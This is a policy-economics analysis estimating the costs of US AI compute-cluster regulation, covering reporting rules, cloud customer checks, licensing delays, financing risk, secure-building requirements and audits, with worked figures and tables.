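| Open-weight developers | Alibaba at Zhangbei, about 213,000 slower GPUs | Run or rent smaller clusters | No |
| Robotics | Figure, up to 100,000 GPUs from 2027 | Rent | Yes, if Nscale builds it |
| Self-driving cars | Tesla's Cortex, 67,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 | Run it | Only at 8-bit |
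| Drug discovery | LillyPod, 1,016 GPUs | Run a small cluster, buy output | No, 5% or less |
| Weather forecasting | GraphCast, 32 chips | Run or rent a few chips | No |
| Public supercomputers | El Capitan, about 44,000 accelerators | Run it | No, but the planned Solstice would be |
| Universities and start-ups | Texas A&M, 760 GPUs | Run a small cluster, rent, buy output | No, under 2% |
| Quantitative finance | High-Flyer, about 10,000 older GPUs | Run a small cluster or rent | No, about 3% |
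| Film and graphics | Rendering centres of many sizes | Run or rent loosely connected GPUs | Rarely, because of the networking condition |

### Anthropic: half of all costs

A project's economics depend less on how much compute it uses than on what share of its budget it spends on compute and how easily it could use something else. Anthropic's prospectus gives unusually good figures for a frontier developer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent this amount in the first half of the year, with revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. Operating costs were therefore about $16.98 billion, of which compute and infrastructure made up 53%, down from about 72% a year earlier by the same calculation.

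Compute takes a similar share of spending at other developers. In Epoch AI's breakdown of accounts for parts of 2025, it made up about 57% of expenses at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Each company's expenses totaled little more than $300 million. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites reported accounts in which OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Some of that money may have paid for things other than compute.

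Frontier developers have few good substitutes for large clusters. Anthropic already uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which protects it against a shortage of any one of them, but all three count towards a threshold measured in operations per second. Anthropic could move some inference to smaller sites, possibly a large amount, since Epoch's estimate of its 2025 spending is $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for research and training. Large training runs are much harder to split up. Better algorithms could save compute, but so far frontier developers have tended to use the savings to train more capable models.

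Anthropic's contracts limit its choices further. Tully counts $630 billion of compute agreements, 70% of them non-cancellable, which means Anthropic must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't use it. If a regulator kept a new cluster switched off, Anthropic's obligation to pay would depend on the contract's terms for changes in the law. Tully also reports that Anthropic, which previously rented most of its chips, has begun to buy them for some data centres that other firms operate. Chips and other equipment account for around 80% of a data centre's cost. As Anthropic buys more of its own, it could take on legal duties that would today fall on Amazon or Microsoft.

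### Lilly: a small part of a large research budget

LillyPod's cost has to be estimated. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip and $38 million per megawatt, its 1,016 GPUs would cost about $85 million to install, or $17 million a year over five years. Electricity and staff might bring the annual total to $20 million. Renting the same number all year at $3.33 an hour, the average rate behind the University of Chicago's figures below, would cost about $30 million. Either estimate is around half a per cent of a $5 billion annual research budget, and the largest drug companies, including Lilly, spend more than $5 billion a year on research.

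By contrast, a small drug discovery firm with the same thousand GPUs and a total budget of $150 million a year would spend between 13% and 20% of that budget on compute. It would have good reason to worry about rental prices even though its cluster was far below the threshold.

Both firms have alternatives. Many cloud companies could supply a thousand GPUs, and most drug discovery jobs can run on older chips if the scientists are willing to wait. Openly available models that predict the shapes of proteins need only a few GPUs for each prediction. Lilly has already bought its hardware, so higher prices would affect only its next purchase. Neither firm can use compute to replace the laboratory work and clinical trials that follow, which take most of the time and money in drug development.

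### Chicago: 140 GPUs and a shared queue

The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Current Cluster Information* (2025) lists 140 GPUs of five types in September 2025, including 16 H100s and 20 H200s. If all 140 had been H100s, the cluster would have had about 1/700 of the threshold speed. It also would not have met the executive order's networking condition, because its internal network runs at 100 gigabits per second and the order required more than that.

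Researchers use the cluster for work ranging from training AI weather models to predicting how the brain responds to films. UChicago DSI's *Powering Discovery* says the cluster has contributed to more than 90 publications and that two people install and maintain it. According to UChicago DSI's *Value Delivered*, the cluster had supplied 810,100 GPU-hours in 2026 as of the latest update, which would have cost $2.7 million to rent, or about $3.33 per GPU-hour. The 90-day training run in the opening section would use 267 times as many GPU-hours.

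The GPU-hours come from the cluster's own records, but the dollar figure is an estimate. According to UChicago DSI's *Methodology*, the records show that a job reserved a GPU, but not which model or whether the job kept it busy. The institute therefore multiplies the hours by an average of public list prices, weighted by the GPUs it has installed. A large customer would normally negotiate a discount. But demand is highest for the newest and most expensive chips, so the average probably understates the list price of what researchers used. The $2.7 million also excludes the staff, power and cooling that the university pays for.

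Compute can still be a noticeable cost for one laboratory. Suppose a research group uses 20,000 GPU-hours a year and spends $400,000 on salaries and other expenses. At $3.33 an hour, compute would cost about $67,000, or 14% of the group's total spending. Because the university owns the cluster, higher rental prices would not change the group's access to existing chips. If the cluster were full, the group could wait longer in the queue, apply for time on a public supercomputer, use a smaller model or rent GPUs. The server room's lack of power is a more immediate obstacle to expansion than regulation.

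The next table applies an assumed 5% rise in compute costs to each case. The figure was chosen only to compare the budgets, and the calculation assumes that the project pays the whole increase.

| Project | Compute's share of costs | Effect of a 5% rise on total costs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 53% | 2.6% | Company accounts |
| Large drug company, $5 billion research budget | 0.4–0.6% | 0.02–0.03% | Modelled |
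| Small drug discovery firm, $150 million budget | 13–20% | 0.7–1% | Modelled |
| University group renting 20,000 GPU-hours | 14% | 0.7% | Published rate, assumed budget |

Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A 5% rise in that cost would have added $280 million, equal to 29% of the $974 million operating profit that Parekh reports for the quarter.

### Where a cluster rule would be felt

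A cluster rule would directly affect frontier developers and large GPU cloud companies, as well as the biggest online platforms if their recommender systems run in clusters above the threshold. It would also affect Figure if its deal with Nscale went ahead at close to the announced size. Figure would have no duty of its own under a rule for owners, but it could not easily move tens of thousands of GPUs to another supplier. Tesla and some government laboratories would need legal advice on whether the rule covered them.

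The rule would affect businesses built on subscriptions and agents through prices and the models available to them. For most of them, the models are likely to matter more. A usage fee increase of a few per cent is small, and customers can switch suppliers at short notice, but switching would not help if a licence delayed the next generation of models from every American developer at once. Start-ups that rent GPUs, small drug discovery firms and university groups without their own hardware are more sensitive to the hourly price, which could rise or fall, as a later section explains.

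A reporting rule or a licence limited to clusters above 10^20 would barely affect weather forecasting, film rendering, most university research or, at least for now, a large drug company. Customer checks could affect smaller users, because a government can set them at any amount of rented compute. Newer chips would also bring some of these users closer to a fixed threshold. On Epoch's projection for Rubin, replacing LillyPod's chips one for one would take it from 5% of the threshold to about 18% at 8-bit precision.

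## What would reporting and customer checks cost?

A reporting rule would cost the owner of a 100,000-GPU cluster less than a tenth of a cent per GPU-hour, based on the government's estimate of the work involved. Checks on cloud customers would cost the industry more in total because they would cover far more firms. Both estimates are forecasts of staff time for rules that never took effect. They exclude losses from leaked secrets, fines or departing customers, any of which could cost an owner more than the paperwork.

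### The BIS reporting rule, step by step

Under the rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024, companies would start the reporting process by emailing BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October. This would apply to any company that has, or plans to have, a cluster above the threshold or a training run of more than 10^26 operations. A notice sent in April would cover plans up to mid-October.

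BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to a request for clarification, and it could ask for more time. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this by email for seven quarters in a row.

The questions would cover training activities, the ownership of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the results of safety tests, and the physical and cyber security for all of these. Because most of these questions concern models, a GPU cloud company that trained none might have little to report beyond the location and computing power of its clusters, though BIS reserved the right to ask about other subjects.

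BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents combined, but gave no wage or dollar figure. It expected to cover at most 15 companies at first. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year on it, or about two working weeks per quarter. If there were only five, each would spend 1,000 hours a year.

Companies had to answer the pilot survey in January 2024, so there should be some data on how long it took them. But the proposal doesn't include that data, which makes it hard to tell whether 5,000 hours is realistic.

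### Customer checks for cloud companies

The customer identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 was much broader. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would apply to every US provider of "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out computing power, storage or networking over the internet. Each provider would have to write a customer identification programme, verify the identity of all its foreign customers, keep the records for two years and certify its compliance annually. It would also have to make sure its foreign resellers ran similar checks, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would have no minimum amount of compute, so they would cover a foreign student renting one small server.

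Commerce estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because Commerce did not know how many firms the rule would affect. The low estimate assumes 25 core companies with 100 new accounts each, and the high one assumes 1,837 companies, including resellers, with 1,000 new accounts each. Each check would take a manager about 20 minutes, which costs $39 at $118 an hour including benefits and overheads. For a firm with every duty under the rule, the separate items add up to about $18,000 a year in the low case and $97,000 in the high case.

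In the high estimate, checking customers accounts for $71.5 million, slightly less than the $72.8 million for keeping the programmes up to date, which Commerce assumed firms might do three times a year.

The account numbers look too low for the largest companies. Commerce believed that four providers dominated the market, yet in its high estimate it assumed 1,000 new accounts for each of them, the same as for a small reseller. A provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million on checks alone, unless it automated most of the work. The estimate also covers only wages, not software or secure storage, and excludes foreign resellers' costs. But many providers already collect similar information, which would reduce the extra work.

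Commerce has not finalised the rule. Comments closed on April 29, 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. A tracker's page for the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final rule paired with the proposal. When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, he removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks also rested on a separate order from January 2021, so Commerce could perhaps revive them.

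A narrower rule has since made some customer checks necessary in practice. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence. Since November 19, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop such companies from getting around controls on physical shipments.

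The threshold is a combined "total processing performance" of 12 million. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip scores nearly the same at 8-bit and 16-bit precision. An H100 scores about 15,800, so around 760 of them reach the threshold. At 8-bit precision, their combined speed is about 1.5% of that of a cluster at the 10^20 line.

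Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) advises data centre operators to review their customer due diligence and notes that the threshold also applies across linked sites. Data centres that already serve customers covered by the rule above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. For other operators, much of the work will probably be finding out who ultimately owns each large customer, which could take far longer than the 20 minutes Commerce allowed for an identity check in 2024.

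### From staff hours to a price per GPU-hour

The BIS estimate can be converted into a price with one of the wages in Commerce's customer rule, $157 an hour for a lawyer including overheads:

333 hours × $157 = about $52,000 a year

Under the same assumptions as for Lilly's cluster in the previous section, a cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips would cost about $2 billion a year. It would supply 876 million GPU-hours if every chip were available all year. Reporting would therefore add 0.003% to the owner's costs, or 0.006 cents per GPU-hour. Even at a wage of $500 an hour, which may be more realistic for senior engineers, reporting would cost about $167,000, less than 0.01% of the cost of the cluster.

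An owner of 1,000 GPUs with the same duty would spread the cost over only a hundredth as many GPU-hours. The table also includes a much more demanding case, in which one company does all 5,000 hours of work that BIS expected from the whole industry.

| Yearly duty on one owner | Cost | 100,000 GPUs | 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS reporting, equal share among 15 companies | $52,000 | 0.003% of costs, 0.006 cents per GPU-hour | 0.26%, 0.6 cents |
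| Customer checks, Commerce's high case | $97,000 | 0.005%, 0.01 cents | 0.5%, 1.1 cents |
| BIS reporting, all 5,000 hours | $785,000 | 0.04%, 0.09 cents | 3.9%, 9 cents |

The hours and wages are government figures, while the cluster costs are modelled. The reporting rows are hypothetical for the 1,000-GPU owner, because a cluster of that size, like Lilly's, is far below the reporting threshold. The customer-check row is more realistic, because Commerce's proposal did not exempt small providers. Commerce considered an exemption but rejected it on the grounds that attackers could use a small provider to reach the wider network.

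Small providers had a clear interest in the outcome. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from i2Coalition, a trade group whose members include web hosts and cloud providers, most of them small or medium-sized. If reporting and customer checks added half a per cent to such a firm's costs, that would be a nuisance but probably wouldn't put it out of business. It would hurt a small firm more if the firm competed mainly on price, because larger rivals could spread the same cost over many more GPU-hours.

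### Few customers or many?

Customer checks could be much cheaper if they covered only customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. Very few rent on that scale, so the burden should be small. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues for using cloud providers as intermediaries that keep records, verify what large customers are doing and help enforce the rules. Providers already hold much of the information needed to tell how much compute a customer has used, and whether the work looks like training or inference, without reading the customer's data.

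A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40% of top speed. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the customer would pay about $208 million. Even if a lawyer spent 200 hours checking that customer, the check would cost $31,400, or 0.015% of the bill. A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several cloud companies, although large training runs are hard to split. To catch this, the companies or the government would have to compare records, which would add some cost.

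The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and its Center for Data Innovation have objected to the effect on open-source projects. Their concern has some basis in the BIS text. Its definition of a company may include "any group of persons who are organized in some manner", so a loose collaboration of volunteers could have to answer technical questions within 30 days. BIS would also ask who possesses a model's weights and how they are protected, which makes little sense once anyone can download a copy.

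For general-purpose models, this objection seems weak at the thresholds BIS proposed. A project that can pay for $208 million of compute almost certainly has a sponsor with lawyers. The objection is stronger for biological models, because a run at their 10^23 threshold would cost only about $208,000 on the same assumptions. If reporting took 333 hours, it would cost a quarter as much as the compute, enough to matter to an academic group. However, BIS planned to handle those models in a separate survey, which could have been much shorter.

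### What the hour counts leave out

Lost business could cost a cloud company far more than the checks. If customer checks left 1% of the GPU-hours on a 100,000-GPU cluster unrented, the owner would lose about $26 million a year in revenue at $3 an hour, some 270 times the $97,000 in Commerce's high case. Commerce did not estimate such losses. It expected foreign resellers to comply and foresaw no impact on them beyond compliance costs.

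Whether customers would leave depends on their alternatives. A small foreign renter that disliked handing over documents could easily switch to a provider outside the US. A developer that needs a whole frontier cluster could not switch as easily, and it already accepts long negotiations over contracts and credit. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to avoid checks by renting abroad, because it covers advanced US chips in data centres worldwide. But this worldwide coverage could encourage some customers to choose providers that use non-US chips.

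Checks could also cost providers money by delaying jobs. If a check held up a job on 1,000 GPUs for one day and the chips stood idle, the provider would lose $72,000 in rent, compared with $39 for the manager's time. Providers could avoid most of this loss by starting the check while still negotiating the contract.

The risk of exposing trade secrets is harder to price. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The answers could reveal how a company protects its models, what dangerous abilities it has found in them and how much hardware it plans to buy over the next six months. The law would require BIS to keep the answers confidential, but hackers could still steal them. Even a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a leak costing $1 billion would have an expected cost of $100,000 a year, nearly twice the cost of the paperwork. Both numbers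 are guesses, and a company's real exposure would depend on how much detail BIS demanded. A cluster's location is probably the least valuable information, since outsiders can already find most large sites.

### Senator Warner's disclosure bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, which would make owners' reports public. He announced the bill in July 2026 as part of a package, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), which argues that communities need accurate figures on data centres' electricity and water use. Owners would have to report on their buildings but not on models or customers.

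*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, sets out the reporting duties in the bill, which would cover every data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it does AI work. A new site would submit estimates of its water use, electricity use and backup power at least 180 days before opening. An existing site would have 180 days from enactment to make its first disclosure, and would then report every year. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the results.

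At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, 25 megawatts can power about 11,000 Blackwell GPUs, not counting cooling. A Blackwell cluster needs roughly 90 megawatts to reach the BIS rule's threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the bill would cover many more owners than the rule. Much of the data should be easy to collect, because operators already measure the power and water they pay for. If reporting took the same 333 hours a year, it would cost a site of this size about 0.02% of its annual budget.

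The legal risk is larger than the cost of paperwork. Negligent failures to report could bring fines of up to $50,000 a day, and knowing failures or materially misleading reports up to $100,000. A month's negligent delay could cost $1.5 million, nearly 30 times the assumed cost of the paperwork. The first report would consist largely of forecasts, and owners might pay outside engineers and lawyers to help show that they had prepared it carefully. It is also unclear who would enforce the rule. According to Warner's summary, the two federal agencies could impose fines, but King & Spalding found that the draft names no federal enforcer and would let states choose to enforce the rule.

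Publication would also give rivals useful information, because anyone who knows a site's electricity use and chip type can estimate its computing capacity, much as Epoch AI does now. The bill would override confidentiality clauses that restrict the required disclosures, so owners could not use contracts with utilities or landlords to keep the figures private.

The bill's most expensive provision may be a tax change rather than its reporting requirements. AI data centres would lose bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct much of the cost of equipment in the first year, unless they obtained a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a green-building standard, or met an approved equivalent. For an $8.4 billion cluster that is 80% equipment by cost, spreading the deduction over a standard five-year tax schedule would cost the owner about $170 million in present value. This assumes a 21%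 tax rate, an 8% discount rate, and that the owner could otherwise deduct the full cost of the equipment at once. King & Spalding think the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

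## What would a licence cost?

Most of the cost of a licence to build or switch on a large cluster would come from delay and the licence's conditions, with fees adding little. In a detailed public model of a 100-megawatt US data centre, opening three months late costs the owner $178 million, about as much as it would gain by charging 1% more for its compute. The modelled loss could be more than twice as large if the chips had already arrived, or close to zero if officials finished their review during construction.

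### The Carnegie model

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, uses a model to compare ten countries as sites for AI data centres. Its US results also show the monetary value of time. The model estimates the life-cycle value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt site filled with Nvidia's GB200 Blackwell chips and owned by a hyperscaler that pays from its own cash flow.

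The valuation takes the rent from the chips over twelve years, subtracts the cost of equipment, buildings, power, staff and taxes, and discounts the result at about 6% a year after inflation. It then adds a terminal value, which is an estimate of what the site is still worth at the end, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The total is about $10 billion.

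A GPU-hour sells for $10 when the chips are new, and the owner sells 70% of the available hours. At full capacity, the site takes in nearly $200 million a month. Income then falls as better chips reach the market, possibly to tens of millions a month, until the owner replaces the chips after four years.

The $10 price is generous. It is just below the paper's cheapest on-demand price, $10.50 in May 2026, and the paper notes that large customers on long contracts pay less than on-demand rates. Epoch AI estimates that a hyperscaler's site costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip and 70% utilisation, that is about $3 for each GPU-hour sold. The Carnegie site therefore earns more than three times its costs at first, and much of its profit comes early.

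Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They worked mostly from public data, although much of the relevant information is private, and they trust the trends more than any single figure. They are much less certain of their revenue estimates than of their cost estimates. The total is also sensitive to the terminal value and to the assumption that each new generation of chips will be as profitable as the last.

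### What a delay costs

The losses in the second column below come directly from the model. The third column is a rough calculation based on another of the model's results, that 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to life-cycle value. On that basis, each 1% increase in price is worth about $170 million.

| Change at a 100-megawatt US site | Loss of life-cycle value | Price rise that would offset it |
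|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million | 1.0% |
| Six-month delay | $353 million | 2.1% |
| One-year delay | $543 million | 3.2% |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million | 5.2% |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 2.6% |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million | 2.0% |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million | 1.0% |

The owner would have to keep the higher price for the life of the site without losing customers. If it could charge more only in the first full year, it would need to raise the price by nearly 10% to make up for a three-month delay. The next section covers whether buyers would pay.

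Oddly, a year's delay costs much less in the table than two six-month delays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that this is because their model discounts cash flows a year at a time. A delay that pushes the chip purchases into the following year defers billions of dollars of spending, which makes the project look better in the model.

A simpler calculation gives similar answers. At a 6% discount rate, a one-year delay in receiving $10 billion costs about $566 million, and a three-month delay costs $145 million. Most of the modelled loss therefore comes from receiving the same profits later. The model may overstate the cost of short delays by about a fifth.

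The loss also depends on how profitable the site would have been. If the price of a GPU-hour started at $8 instead of $10, life-cycle value would fall by about a third, and a three-month delay would cost nearer $120 million. According to the paper, the analysis should be similar for a one-gigawatt site because most costs rise in line with capacity, so a three-month delay there would cost roughly $1.8 billion.

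Even that figure could be too low for a frontier developer. A company that gets its cluster late also trains its next model late, and may lose customers to a rival whose cluster opened first. The paper gives this as one reason delay matters so much, but its model values a developer's own use of the chips at their rental price, which doesn't account for the loss of a lead.

### How long would a review take?

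The closest US comparison is the export licence, which companies already need from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell certain technology abroad. The waiting times for these licences come from records or surveys, not models.

In fiscal 2023 the average BIS licence application took 38 days. A July letter to the bureau, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), puts the 2025 average at 62 days. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation published in Transport Topics, gives an average of 76 days for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan in the first half of 2025, based on figures from the industry's trade association.

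*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, found much longer waits. The legal limit is 90 days, but 56% of respondents had average waits of more than 180 days, and a third had waits of 300 days or more. However, only 31 firms gave substantive answers, they heard about the survey through trade associations that want faster licensing, and firms with bad experiences were probably more likely to reply. The median wait was 210 days for firms with China as a main market and 135 days for the others. A US company applying to run a cluster at home would presumably raise fewer of the concerns that delay sales to China.

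BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and approved 85% of them. A licence for clusters above 10^20 operations per second would produce perhaps a few dozen applications a year, each far more complicated than one for a routine export. Staffing could matter more than the number of applications. Nearly a fifth of the employees in BIS's licensing unit had left by early 2026, and the bureau suspended licence processing for a time in early 2025. A 43-day government shutdown later that year slowed it further, according to a person familiar with the bureau's work. An owner might worry more about applying just before another interruption than about the average wait.

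Fees are small by comparison. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put direct permitting fees for a data centre at under 1% of total costs. A compute licence could cost even less. Suppose the regulator had 100 employees, each costing $240,000 a year in pay and benefits, the average that the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) uses for new BIS staff. If the 21 sites known to be above the threshold at the end of May 2026 split that bill equally, each would pay about $1.1 million a year.

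A 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's figures, and the fee would be 0.03% of that. Each day of delay in opening the site costs about $2 million, so its owner would gain from paying double the fee if that shortened the review by even one day.

### Before or after the chips arrive

The cost of a review depends heavily on when it starts. In the Carnegie model, a typical US project takes 24 months from approval to its first running chips, and another 12 to reach full capacity. A six-month review that started at the same time as construction would end 18 months before the first chips ran, and might cost nothing beyond the application. Data centre permits already work somewhat like this. An industry operator said that permitting usually proceeds at several sites at once, alongside planning, and that finding power is a bigger bottleneck.

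A review costs the owner much more if it starts after the chips arrive. The chips usually come last, so until then the owner of the $3.8 billion site has spent at most about $760 million, the fifth of the cost that isn't equipment. Afterwards, nearly all of the money is tied up in hardware that loses value whether or not anyone uses it.

Leaving the Carnegie site's full capacity idle for three months would cost the owner almost $600 million in rent. After subtracting electricity and 21% federal tax, the owner would be about $450 million worse off, two and a half times the $178 million in the model. The model's figure is lower because it delays the chip purchases along with the income. Here the owner has already bought the chips and loses their highest-earning months. The owner could recover a little by keeping the chips in service longer, but by then they would rent for far less.

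An owner with a lower profit margin has less income to lose. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt, owning and running the site for three months costs about $210 million, and the owner would have to pay most of that even if the chips were switched off.

The next table applies these daily losses to the waiting times above. It assumes that the whole site is ready at once and, in the last column, that rental prices hold steady during the wait.

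| Length of review | Where the figure comes from | Loss if the chips are not yet bought | Loss if the chips sit idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days | BIS average, fiscal 2023 | $75 million | $190 million |
| 76 days | Chip exports to allies, early 2025 | $150 million | $380 million |
| 90 days | Legal limit for export licences | $175 million | $445 million |
| 180 days | Exceeded at 56% of firms surveyed | $350 million | $890 million |

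Real sites open in phases, so an owner might have only a quarter of its chips waiting at any time. A law could also let the owner operate while its application was pending or give it provisional approval before it ordered any chips. Either measure would probably save owners more than abolishing the fee. But the risk of idle chips could grow if chip makers insist on fixed delivery dates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that chips could then end up in warehouses when a site isn't ready.

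These losses apply to a licence to build a cluster or switch it on. If each large training run needed a licence instead, the chips could do other work during the wait. If that work filled 80% of the cluster, the idle-chip loss would fall by about 80%. The developer would still get its new AI model later, and the Carnegie model can't estimate the cost of that delay.

### Borrowing money for a cluster that may not get its licence

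The Carnegie site has no debt, so it is a poor guide to a GPU cloud company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers will fund about half of the $2.9 trillion of data centre spending through 2029 with their own cash. Much of the rest will have to come from lenders and outside investors, who would want to know what happens to their money if the government refuses or withdraws a licence.

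According to A&O Shearman, lenders to GPU cloud companies may take both the GPUs and the main customer contracts as security. A licence could weaken that security if it belonged to the operator rather than the cluster, because a lender that seized the GPUs after a default would need its own licence, or a buyer with one, before they could run at full scale. Letting licences pass to a lender or a new owner would remove much of this problem at almost no cost to the government.

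The effect of a higher interest rate is easier to calculate than the chance of one. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs costs $5.9 million, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Computing hardware accounts for $3.4 million (about $47,200 per GPU) and the physical infrastructure around it for $2.5 million (about $34,700 per GPU).

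Epoch AI converts costs of this kind into yearly payments by multiplying servers by 0.24 and buildings by 0.13. An interest rate of 6.4%, with repayment over five years for servers and 11 for buildings, gives nearly the same multipliers. Adding one percentage point to the rate then has this effect on each GPU:

at 6.4%: (0.240 × $47,200) + (0.129 × $34,700) = about $15,800 a year

at 7.4%: (0.2465 × $47,200) + (0.136 × $34,700) = about $16,350 a year

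The difference is about $550 a year per GPU. At 70% utilisation, the owner sells 6,132 hours a year on each GPU, so it would need to earn another nine cents per GPU-hour to cover the difference, which adds about 3% to a cost of $3. For a company with 100,000 GPUs, the extra cost would be $55 million a year. The reporting rule in the previous section would have cost a cluster of that size about $52,000.

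Would lenders really ask for a whole percentage point? There is no measured premium for licensing risk on clusters, but a rough rule of credit pricing gives a sense of scale:

extra interest = yearly chance of losing the licence × share of the loan lost

If a lender expected to lose half of its money when a licence failed, a 2% chance of failure each year would justify one extra percentage point of interest. The loss might be smaller, because the owner could sell the GPUs or split them into clusters below the threshold. The chance of failure would depend on how clearly the law set out the grounds for refusal. A licence that an official could withdraw at will would worry lenders far more than one with published criteria and a right of appeal.

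Lenders could also refuse to release money before approval. The borrower would avoid the higher rate but would have to start construction later and face the losses from delay.

### Conditions and secure buildings

A government can attach almost any condition to a licence, and some conditions have required very large investments. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia and Cerebras, another chip maker, received permission to export to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia only with dollar-for-dollar investment in the US. On those terms, a $3.8 billion cluster in the Gulf would require another $3.8 billion of investment in the US. That second investment may earn a return, but somebody has to finance it. Each such licence also needs its own negotiation, which takes time.

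For a US cluster, the most expensive likely condition is protection against theft by foreign governments. The strictest level under discussion is Security Level 5, or SL5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the requirements. The network would have no connection to the outside world. Buildings would follow an adapted version of the construction rules for rooms where US officials handle secret intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals. Staff would undergo deep vetting, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

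There appears to be no public estimate of what all this would add to the cost of a frontier cluster. The draft contains technical requirements but no prices. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by IAPS, a think tank that interviewed or consulted 21 security experts, concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, but its summary does not say how much cheaper. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) finds that companies could use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running models, but its summary gives no cost either.

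The Carnegie results at least show how much different costs would matter. Everything except the equipment accounts for about $760 million of the site's $3.8 billion cost. If secure construction added a quarter to that $760 million, the owner would spend another $190 million, roughly the cost of a three-month delay. Fifty extra security staff at $240,000 each would add $12 million a year, or 1.4% of the site's yearly costs. Both assumptions are guesses, but even if they were too low by half, a large developer could probably absorb the expense.

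Restrictions on how the owner uses the cluster could cost much more. If security procedures cut utilisation from 70% to 65%, revenue would fall by about 7% and life-cycle value by about 12%, or $1.2 billion, more than twice the cost of a year's delay. RAND acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make its design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A GPU cloud company with thousands of customers who come and go could hardly operate under those restrictions.

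Training would face limits too. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each system with direct access to a protected model inside a single building and restrict how fast data could leave it, which they accept might make training across several sites infeasible. They also note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate host processor for some protections that the draft calls for building into the AI chip. New hardware features take years to develop, so a licence that required full SL5 protection today could mean a long delay.

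The draft aims only to have developers prepare now so that they could switch to SL5 within six months if they chose to, with the strongest protection available by 2028 or 2029. A licence that followed this approach would require suitable buildings early but postpone the operating restrictions until a developer had a model worth protecting at that level.

### Outside audits

No standard price exists for an audit of a frontier developer. The Decoder reports that AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff. This is only a rough guide to what a specialist team might cost, because AVERI does not sell audits and the money may have to last for more than a year.

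If a developer paid $13 million every year for a team of that size, the cost would equal 1.5% of the yearly cost of a single 100-megawatt site. But an audit of safety practices covers the whole company, and a developer with 20 times as much compute would need more auditors, though not 20 times as many. For comparison, Anthropic's compute cost about $62 million a day in the second quarter of 2026.

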